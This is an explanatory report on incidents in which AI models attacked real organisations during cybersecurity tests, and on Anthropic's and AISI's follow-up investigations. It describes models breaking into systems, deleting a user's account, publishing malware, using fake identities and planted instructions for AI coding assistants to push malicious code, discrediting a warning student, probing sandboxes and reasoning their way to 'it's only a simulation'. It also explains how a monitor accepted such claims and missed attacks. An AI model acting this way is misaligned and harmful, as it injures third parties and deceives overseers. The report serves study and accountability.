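Opus 4.7 did not believe it was in a simulation. When Anthropic asked it partway through the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, and when asked whether it was authorised to be there, it said yes 75% of the time. It usually thought the company had made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

Resampling suggests that this model's behaviour depended more on whether access was authorised than on whether the company was real. In unedited reruns, it engaged with the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was only reading. A direct note from the operator that access was prohibited reduced it to zero.

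This is the most reassuring result of the investigation, because it means clear instructions would probably have prevented the attack. But in only 1.5% of reruns did the model express any doubt, without being asked, about who owned the system or whether it had permission. When Anthropic asked who exactly had granted the authorisation, the model answered every time that nobody had.

The internal research model, which Anthropic praised in July as the best behaved, had stopped mostly by luck. The researchers tested this by resampling, rerunning the model for up to ten actions from the moment it recognised the real company, and it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. It never backed off when they replaced the company's name with an invented one, and always did when they wrote into its reasoning that the target was real, so evidence of real victims did affect it.

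How much luck was involved depends on whether every further ten actions gave the model a new, independent 5.5% chance of stopping, which Anthropic could not determine. If so, it would more likely than not have stopped within about 130 actions. If the same reasoning kept it going each time, it might have continued indefinitely.

After Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model always gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The Opus 4.6 version had tried to give up without this instruction, and might have harmed nobody if its abort command had worked. Testers can therefore prevent some of these attacks with little effort by making sure that tasks are solvable and that a model can quit.

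### Rerunning the scenario on newer models

All four incidents came from one contractor's tests, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes them as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. That reasonably describes how the models got online, but it can't fully explain the incidents, because different models behave differently in the same situation. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, and a newer model, Claude Opus 5, held back every time.

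A single turn from another model's episode gives limited evidence about how a model behaves, so Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that models went through from the start. An AI auditor ran the simulation, and the task could not be solved within the permitted scope. The researchers counted how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

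Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. Anthropic describes this as an improvement that still leaves cause for concern. Both new models clearly improve on Mythos 5, but the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had somewhat lower rates, at 21% and 22%. The figures look more like the result of one unusually bad model than a steady improvement.

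Anthropic advises caution about all of these rates. They are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often similar conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions, arise in ordinary use. Every model that took a severely harmful action had correctly written that its surroundings were fake in some way. A model that behaves badly only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation might behave well in reality. However, Mythos 5 wrongly made the same judgement when it was on the real internet.

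In one of two further simulations, models could finish ordinary programming tasks only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried this in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst here too, although it reports a higher rate, 70%, for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The other was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, including a message board. None of the eight regular Claude models carried out the attack. A version of Claude that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. This supports the view that reward hacking in training contributed to what OpenAI's agents did.

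### Training and the changes Anthropic made

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. One likely contributor is that much of a model's training takes place in simulated environments, so a model that assumes it is in a simulation is usually right. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that nothing was real. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in "a sandbox anyway". Such justifications became less common as training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded them consistently.

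A decision by Anthropic's staff probably made things worse. The company had prepared some training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy.

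Anthropic now says leaving out the tasks was a mistake and no longer thinks the tasks were particularly responsible for the laziness. In a later experiment, it finished training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with a wider set of such tasks. This copy averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

Anthropic also paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and has since resumed them on new terms. It asks its partners to keep tests off the internet by default, verify this before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable and monitor runs as they happen. Prompts should now tell a model not to access the internet, whereas they used to say it had no access. The old statement could be false, which would give a model that believed it a reason to treat everything it reached as fake.

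Monitoring may be less reliable than the new terms suggest. Anthropic tested its existing systems against the incidents and found that the filters on its released products would have blocked the three it studied in depth. But a monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation, much the same error Anthropic's staff had made in July. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not.

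### What Anthropic did not find

Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to conceal actions and no goal beyond the assigned task. A single copy of Claude carried out each attack while still looking for its flag. In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, hundreds of agents shared discoveries and took on each other's goals. In relation to Hinton's warning, the Claude incidents are evidence that a model may harm people while pursuing a goal somebody gave it, but not that a model may acquire aims of its own.

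After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity. Finding the known cases is some evidence that the search works, but a model from the same family did the reviewing, and people could check only a small part of the results. The September account leaves out the British government's test of Mythos 5, which AISI (2026) investigated separately.

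Nearly everything known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic. By the time it published its September account, the company had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR was to have wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who could share confidential information. The agreement was initially for eight weeks and could be extended.

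The result is not yet public. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, contained no report on the Claude incidents as of 23 November. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's August risk report, but it is based only on that report and is not an investigation of the incidents. For now, outsiders can check Anthropic's interpretation against the record only for Mythos 5, whose transcript the company has released.

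## The incidents at Meta and Google

Meta and Google have disclosed much less about their models' break-ins than Anthropic has about Claude's. Both companies' incidents happened in tests that Irregular ran, so it is unclear how many separate failures there were.

### What Meta confirmed

On 5 August, the day Hinton spoke, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity evaluation. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access, and that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", much as other companies' models had done (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta did not name the model or the hacked company.

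The Information, a technology news site, reported the other details, citing unnamed sources. It said the model was Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had promoted as its most capable model for coding and agent tasks, and that the model had altered the victim's internal environment. The alteration was potentially the most serious part of the incident, because changing a system can do damage that reading its files does not.

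Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* that The Information also published the story first. Meta then confirmed the report, though it may have been about to announce the incident anyway. It promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts".

By November, Meta had given a somewhat fuller account, which EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) summarises. Meta said that a prerelease version of Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a vulnerability in early July, accessed information and changed a website's database. Its security team had reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity. This account confirms the main points of The Information's report, assuming that the altered "internal environment" was the database. EconoTimes does not say whether the account was the promised retrospective.

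For Hinton's argument, the most important question is whether the model recognised that the website belonged to a real company and carried on anyway. Neither Meta's August statement nor the EconoTimes summary answers this. Muse Spark 1.1 may not have recognised that the company was real, or it may have carried on despite knowing, as Claude Opus 4.7 did.

### The letter to Zuckerberg

Two days after Meta's confirmation, Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator from Delaware, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. She was the only senator to sign the letter. She asked for written answers by 7 September, including a time-stamped account of the incident and complete transcripts of the model's reasoning and actions. She also asked whether anyone had monitored the test in real time, whether the task was solvable, and whether any Meta model had done something similar before.

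Her best question was how Meta had established what the model was trying to do. She asked whether Meta had rerun the model from earlier points, questioned it about its behaviour or repeated the evaluation with controlled changes. Anthropic used all three methods on its own incidents and revised its explanation within six weeks as a result. Meta's account, as reported by EconoTimes, mentions only a review of records.

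The letter overstates what Meta's model did. Blunt Rochester wrote of "successful efforts by these models to gain unauthorized internet access". OpenAI's agents did gain such access, but Meta's model, like Claude, ran on machines that were already online.

### Gemini's three break-ins

On 18 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, and Google confirmed it. Gemini was doing a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional company with the same name as a real one, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). In one case, the model guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In the other two, it used login credentials it had found in a public repository.

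Google said that Gemini ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google had made sure the three companies knew about the break-ins, which it said caused no damage and which it did not regard as misalignment. Kerns (2026) noted in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model reportedly took no information.

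If this description is right, the Google incidents are the least like what Hinton warned about. In all three cases, the model attacked systems it had identified as part of the exercise and stopped without anyone telling it to. Three cases is a small sample, since a model that stopped only half the time would still have a one in eight chance of stopping in all three.

Another reason for caution is that reruns showed Anthropic's internal research model had stopped mostly by luck. Google does not mention a similar check in its reported statements. It is plausible that Gemini believed the websites were fair targets, but Anthropic accepted this kind of claim about its own models too quickly.

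Google knew about the break-ins weeks before the public did. Irregular told Sabin that it notified all the relevant AI companies in late July. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, writes that Google knew in July but said nothing until the *Journal* contacted it. According to the *Journal* passage he quotes, Google's reason was that the hacks did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm and the model had stopped each time.

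This is a defensible reason for ranking the incidents below the attack on Hugging Face. It is a weaker reason for staying silent about them, because outsiders were trying to find out how common such cases were, and a case in which the model stopped would have been useful evidence.

On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Later that month it published its own account, which it said it had timed "to follow public comments from all relevant customers". Google had not yet commented, so anyone reading the account in August could reasonably have concluded that only the other three companies were affected.

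### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the customers' disclosures mainly to one exercise, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company get into a production database. Irregular gave the model an invented company name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. The firm usually checks that an invented name is not in use, but this time it missed a little-known website with a matching domain name.

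In most runs, the models attacked the simulated target as intended, but in a few they targeted the real website without being instructed to leave the simulated network. Irregular says this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

OpenAI had the same problem in Irregular's tests, in an incident separate from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. Irregular had told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July, according to EconoTimes.

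The reason the tests were online is less clear. Irregular says the internet access was unintentional, and on 3 November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that isolation controls had not been configured. But a person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular did not fully agree on procedures for evaluations that typically had internet access. Both explanations could be true if Irregular ran some tests online on purpose and had no clear agreement with the companies about which ones. Irregular argues that some realistic tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet.

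Lahav also said that Irregular had corrected the error the same day, and mentioned time pressure. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. The error was apparently easy to fix, but nobody had noticed it, and Irregular's tests reached real systems from at least January, the date of Anthropic's earliest case, until at least early July.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was surprised the AI companies had not been monitoring the tests in real time. Irregular's answer is that hacking tests produce huge logs full of activity that looks malicious, so a monitor designed to detect attacks flags almost everything. This only partly answers the criticism, because if a test is supposed to be offline, any connection to the outside world is a sign that something is wrong, whether or not it looks like an attack. The problem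 is harder to spot when the test is meant to have some internet access.

CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that Irregular gave few details of its fixes. Irregular has promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, but as of early November it had not announced a publication date.

### How much independent evidence there is

Four leading AI companies disclosed within two months that their models had broken into real systems. All four used the same vendor, Irregular, which says the cases come from the same underlying issue. The disclosures are therefore weaker evidence that containment was failing across the industry than they would be if the companies had been running separate tests. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concludes that what alarmed people was "substantially one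 problem at one supplier".

That is mostly right about how the models reached the internet. The disclosures from Meta and Google add little to the evidence that sandboxes fail, because Anthropic had already disclosed the same fault. They are also weak evidence that break-ins are becoming more frequent. The break-ins at Irregular were spread over at least six months, and the disclosures came close together because companies and Irregular started searching their records in July.

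However, the shared fault doesn't explain why models from four developers attacked the systems it exposed. Irregular says the main incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any specific model, since most leading models would have found the website easy to exploit. This is reassuring about Muse Spark or Gemini in particular but not about leading models in general, because it suggests that a willingness to attack a real system when it resembles the assigned target is common, rather than a flaw in one company's training.

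The low rate of incidents is not very reassuring either. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six runs, or about 1 in 23,500, which is broadly consistent with Irregular's figure. But most runs never brought a model into contact with a stranger's system, so these rates mainly reflect how rarely that happened. They are weak evidence of how often a model would hold back once it reached such a system. Anthropic's reruns are much better evidence of that, and nothing comparable is public for Meta or Google.

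Irregular's explanation also fits some cases better than others. One exercise with one unlucky name can easily account for the website in OpenAI's case. It doesn't obviously account for Gemini entering three different companies, although Irregular says that case involved the same issues. It fits Claude Mythos 5 worst, because that model published malware on a public registry. Irregular told reporters that the incidents involved no "sophisticated cyber action", but Martin pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the "extensive lengths" to which Anthropic says its model went.

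The attack on Hugging Face is separate in any case, because OpenAI ran that test itself. It is therefore reasonable to count two independent containment failures, one at OpenAI and one at Irregular. The failure at Irregular exposed models from four developers.

### Disclosures since September

Willison's running list of such incidents covers only four developers. The entries after Google's disclosure, which run to 10 October, concern OpenAI and Anthropic. The list is weak evidence that other developers have had no incidents, because Google's would probably not be on it if the *Journal* had not asked about them.

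The later cases are more useful as independent evidence because Willison's accounts of them do not involve Irregular. In September, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis while working on a web research benchmark. Three of the four then reported that OpenAI agents had in May attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages.

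The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records and found that OpenAI's agents had also edited the foundation's wikis, tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to its data service. Willison thinks the same agents, or similar ones, probably did most of this, so it may not be a separate failure.

Anthropic disclosed another case on 9 October without naming the websites involved. *The New York Times*, citing two people with knowledge of the incidents, reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. The department did not process them. This was much less serious than a break-in, but agents had again acted on a real organisation's systems.

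## The British government test of Claude Mythos 5

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed its test of Claude Mythos 5 on 4 August, the day before Hinton spoke. Irregular says that internet access in its own tests was a mistake, but AISI had switched it on deliberately, so an accidental connection can't explain what the model did. Mythos 5 also spent much of its effort deceiving people, whereas the earlier incidents mostly involved attacks on machines.

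### The task and the attack

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Seven models made a total of 122 attempts to find a flag on these networks. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, and because a capable human attacker would have it too. It also switched off the developers' filters. The instructions did not tell the agents to avoid the internet or to leave strangers alone. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

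In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol, but most were part of one agent's sustained effort, so the share of runs is a better guide to how common the behaviour was. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. That is far more often than in Irregular's tests, presumably in part because all of AISI's agents could reach the internet.

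In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then reasoned that the target network got software from GitHub, where programmers publish and review code, and looked for a project there that it could corrupt. This method, called a supply-chain attack, reaches the victim through software the victim already trusts. Mythos 5 found the project by searching for words that matched the theme of the exercise. The project's maintainer was a real developer with no connection to the test.

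Mythos 5 proposed a malicious code change to the project, then used several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. It also planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants that might read the project. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix it while trying to put the code back, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer never approved the change.

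Anthropic also examined the other eight runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 had published a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. In AISI's test, one agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Something similar happened on a larger scale on OpenAI's message board.

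Nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, which is similar to Hinton's point about subgoals. The model had to find a flag, decided that it needed a stranger's cooperation and lied to get it. In Anthropic's tests, the same model had published a malicious package but had not tried to win over a particular person or talk its way out of being caught.

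In some prompts, AISI mistakenly put the network an agent needed for the intended solution off-limits, so the task looked impossible within the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden network in 7 of 10 runs with this error. The error probably encouraged the model to look for other routes, but AISI says it does not fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in some runs with correct instructions.

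### How AISI noticed

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code change on GitHub, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The out-of-scope activity had begun on 25 July, but nobody had been monitoring the runs for it as they happened.

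AISI says its investigations found no real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. A busier or more trusting maintainer might have approved the change.

AISI also notes that its test conditions do not reflect how companies release these models to the public. This is less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for most models because, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers it to invited partners for defensive security work without the safety classifiers built into its general-release counterpart, Fable 5.

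AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. It is also checking that tasks have a permitted solution.

### Replaying the attack

In August, AISI could not say how far Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. On 23 October it published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack using a form of resampling, the method Anthropic had applied to its own incidents.

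When an agent runs out of room for the full record of a long task, it writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited it as if the model had learned more facts earlier. In every version, they replaced misleading words such as "persona", which described real people as part of the exercise. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the agent was on the live internet, that the match with the exercise's theme was a coincidence, that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people.

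The model then continued for up to 50 turns. Another AI system simulated the responses of GitHub and other services, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. They counted a run as a continued attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

The clarifications did not change how often Mythos 5 attacked. With all 16 in place, it continued in all 25 runs. The sample is small, but a model with a true rate much below 86% would be unlikely to continue in every run.

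According to one clarification, the attack would not even lead to the flag, so it is hard to explain the result as a model knowingly accepting harm to others to pass a test. Inertia seems a better explanation, at least in part. The edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so Mythos 5 was reading contradictory notes, and it followed the plan rather than the warnings.

A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. That 12% is still a very high failure rate for an explicit order not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such an instruction would normally come in the operator's prompt, where it might be more effective than in a summary.

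### Saying that an attack is harmful and doing it anyway

The researchers also gave Mythos 5 the same edited summaries and asked it directly about the attack. With about four clarifications, it said more than half the time that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. Further clarifications made it say so more often but did not change how often it attacked.

Asking a model whether an action is wrong can therefore be a poor way to find out whether it will take that action. Mythos 5 could evidently work out the right answer, but it did not act on it in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may generalise better to direct questions than to difficult, lengthy work, but they lack the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

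A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that a direct question forces a model to consider harm, while an agent working on a task may never do so. Models explicitly considered real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. They attacked anyway in those runs, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, showed a similar gap. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. However, the result depends somewhat on the wording. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap, so the evidence is stronger for those three.

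Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project as evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise, but many human programmers use Claude and have such a file. In 17%, it argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer could not be an outsider. That argument assumes that the attack was authorised, which was in question.

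All the invalid justifications the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning", and it resembles the biased reasoning that Anthropic found. The pattern is slightly weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it looks, because the maintainer was real, and a false conclusion is more likely than a true one to require a bad argument.

As an attack went on, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that the maintainer was simulated. This change is harder to explain away. The researchers had Opus 5 review what Mythos 5 had seen in those 25 runs, and Opus 5 judged that the new evidence pointed the other way in 18 of them and favoured a link to the exercise in only one. Opus 5 is a related model and could share some of Mythos 5's blind spots, but that would probably make it too lenient towards Mythos 5.

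### Newer models and awareness of being tested

Replaying a single incident could exaggerate its quirks, so AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and named the target the model was allowed to attack. The researchers recorded how often a model then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason it gave in its chain of thought.

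| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
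| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

A low rate does not always reflect restraint. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mainly because it found the attack too difficult. A more capable model with the same attitude might attack often. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be an underestimate, since the model ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its chain of thought in only 2% of runs. A model that recognises such a test may behave well because of it, in which case its low attack rate would be weak evidence of how it behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

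As in Anthropic's simulated exercises, a model's belief that nothing is real could also raise its attack rate. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra said that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be too high. But Mythos 5 also said that real people were simulated, and AISI cites an OpenAI finding that a model voiced such suspicions 0.76% of the time in ordinary internal use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says that nothing is real.

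The replay is another reason not to rely too heavily on the low rates. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 hardly ever completed an attack in the 100 challenges, but in the replay they frequently continued one already under way. Some of this difference arises because the replay's count included preparations. The difference also suggests that the newer models are better at not starting an attack than at abandoning one they find in their own notes.

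### Where Anthropic and AISI disagree

Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day as AISI's follow-up. Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It rated the case about as serious as the malicious package from its own tests. Mythos 5 had strayed somewhat less from its task this time, since it tried permitted methods first.

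The two organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their conclusions that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model are not fully independent. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may partly explain why the newer models did better, whereas AISI says it cannot confidently separate better alignment from greater awareness of being tested.

Both explanations could be partly right. The newer models mostly gave scope or harm as their reason for not attacking, which supports Anthropic's view, but models could also be expected to give those reasons if they suspected an alignment test. Anthropic knows much more about how it trained the models, but it also has an interest in the more flattering explanation. Given the published results, AISI's caution seems justified.

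AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. AISI tested the model later and is now trying to make its simulations realistic enough for clearer comparisons. It is also giving METR the transcripts of the July incident for an independent review.

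## What the incidents share and where they differ

Four AI companies and one government institute have described tests in which a model acted against real people or organisations. The press described them all in similar terms, but the models got online in different ways and reacted differently to real systems. The table compares the eight main cases. Nearly every entry relies on information from the organisation that made the model or ran the test, and some details for Meta are missing because it has published little.

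| Case | Route to the internet | Instructions to the model | Recognised real targets? | Stopped? | Agents | Who noticed, and when | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face | Agents exploited software flaws | Solve a hacking task | Many did | A few refused, most carried on | About 700 | Hugging Face within 5 days, OpenAI after 9 | Private code, data and credentials taken |
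| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Misconfiguration | Find a flag in an offline simulation | Not established | Tried to quit, but kept attacking | One | Anthropic, after about 7 months | Machine taken over, private information read |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Misconfiguration | Find a flag in an offline simulation | Yes | No | One in each of 4 runs | Anthropic, in its July search | User data taken, an account deleted |
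| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | Misconfiguration | Find a flag in an offline simulation | Considered it, then decided they were simulated | No | One | PyPI removed the package within about an hour; Anthropic found the cause in July | 15 systems ran malware, one firm's database entered |
| Anthropic's research model | Misconfiguration | Find a flag in an offline simulation | Late in the run | Yes, mostly by luck | One | Anthropic, in its July search | Files taken, remote-control script installed |
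| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Misconfiguration | Not public | Not public | Not public | One, as far as is known | Irregular told Meta about 3 weeks later | A website's database changed |
| Google's Gemini | Misconfiguration | Attack a fictional company | Yes, eventually | Yes, according to Google | One in each of 3 runs | Irregular told Google about 2 months later | Three systems entered; no damage, according to Google |
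| Claude Mythos 5, British test | AISI allowed it on purpose | Find a flag; nothing about leaving outsiders alone | Mostly said they were simulated | No | Mainly one | AISI, after 3 days | None found |

### Which headline words fit

The word "escaped" fits only the incident in the first row. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, applied it to Gemini, although the article's summary attributes the incident to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, was more careful, telling NPR's listeners that Meta's model had not hacked its way out of anything and saying only of OpenAI's case that it "did kind of go rogue".

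"Hacked" holds up better. It is accurate for every case except the British test, where the main attack failed.

"Rogue" is harder to assess because it has no settled meaning. It fits OpenAI's agents and Mythos 5 well if it means acting against the operators' wishes, but nothing in the table supports it if it means having hostile aims of one's own. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed the idea to OpenAI, but in the quoted statement its chief executive, Sam Altman, refers to "a significant security incident".

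The word "rogue" also appears in the title of SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, about the British test. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas had warned the project's maintainer about the malicious code, and the agent then used a fake account to discredit the student. The agent did this because the warning threatened its plan for getting the flag, though it looks like malice.

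### Escape, operator error and misalignment

A model escapes when it gets past a barrier meant to contain it. OpenAI's agents did this. Anthropic pointed out the contrast in July, writing that Claude had reached the internet "via an open path". The models from Meta and Google also reached it that way. AISI says its own case was not an escape either, and that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's systems.

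That is only mildly reassuring about Mythos 5. An agent that already has internet access has little reason to break out, and in Anthropic's later simulations the model often tried to get past its sandbox. Hinton also spoke of an ability to "escape control", which is broader than escaping a sandbox. For three days, AISI's staff had lost control of what Mythos 5 was doing, even though it never left the environment they had given it.

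Whether a model was misaligned is a separate question that depends on what it did once online. The attack on Hugging Face involved both an escape and misalignment. Nobody had asked the agents to leave their sandboxes, and OpenAI itself describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

Mythos 5 (in both tests) and Opus 4.7 were misaligned but did not escape. Anthropic graded its three main cases from red to green and gave Mythos 5 red for ignoring strong evidence that its surroundings were real. Opus 4.7 got only yellow for its lack of concern about real-world effects. Yellow seems a bit generous for a model that deleted a user's account at a company it knew to be real, though it responded well when told that it lacked permission.

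The early version of Opus 4.6 probably belongs with them, because it took over a stranger's machine between attempts to quit, but Anthropic has assessed that case only briefly. The research model is a milder example, because it made a serious effort to find out whether its targets were real but misinterpreted what it found. If Google's account is right, Gemini's break-ins were neither escape nor clear misalignment. Nobody outside Meta has enough information to classify Muse Spark 1.1.

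Operator error contributed to all of these cases, but that doesn't rule out misalignment as another cause or show that the models behaved acceptably. Opus 4.7 would never have reached the company it attacked if Irregular had isolated its machines, but the open connection would probably have done no harm if the model had checked whether it had permission.

The mistake excuses some of what the models did. If testers tell a model that it is offline, it has a good reason to treat the first systems it meets as fake. The excuse gets weaker as evidence accumulates that the systems are real, and weaker still if the model notices that evidence and keeps going. It is weakest in the British test, where AISI had not told Mythos 5 that it was offline.

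In its October summary, AISI also separates the two causes. It says a test environment has to prevent harm however a model behaves, and treats the failure of alignment as an additional problem. The distinction matters outside testing because people often connect agents to the internet to do useful work. Better sandboxes for hacking tests won't protect anyone from an agent with legitimate access.

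### What the cases have in common

All the cases in the table began as hacking tests, and the testers had switched off or reduced the usual safeguards in at least those run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. In most of the well-documented cases, the intended solution was also blocked or very hard to reach. Many of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, two of the Claude models had lost contact with their targets, and some of AISI's prompts wrongly prohibited use of the necessary network. Anthropic says it had never tested its models on an exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether it was simulated. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents were also long, at roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which gave the models plenty of time to exhaust legitimate approaches.

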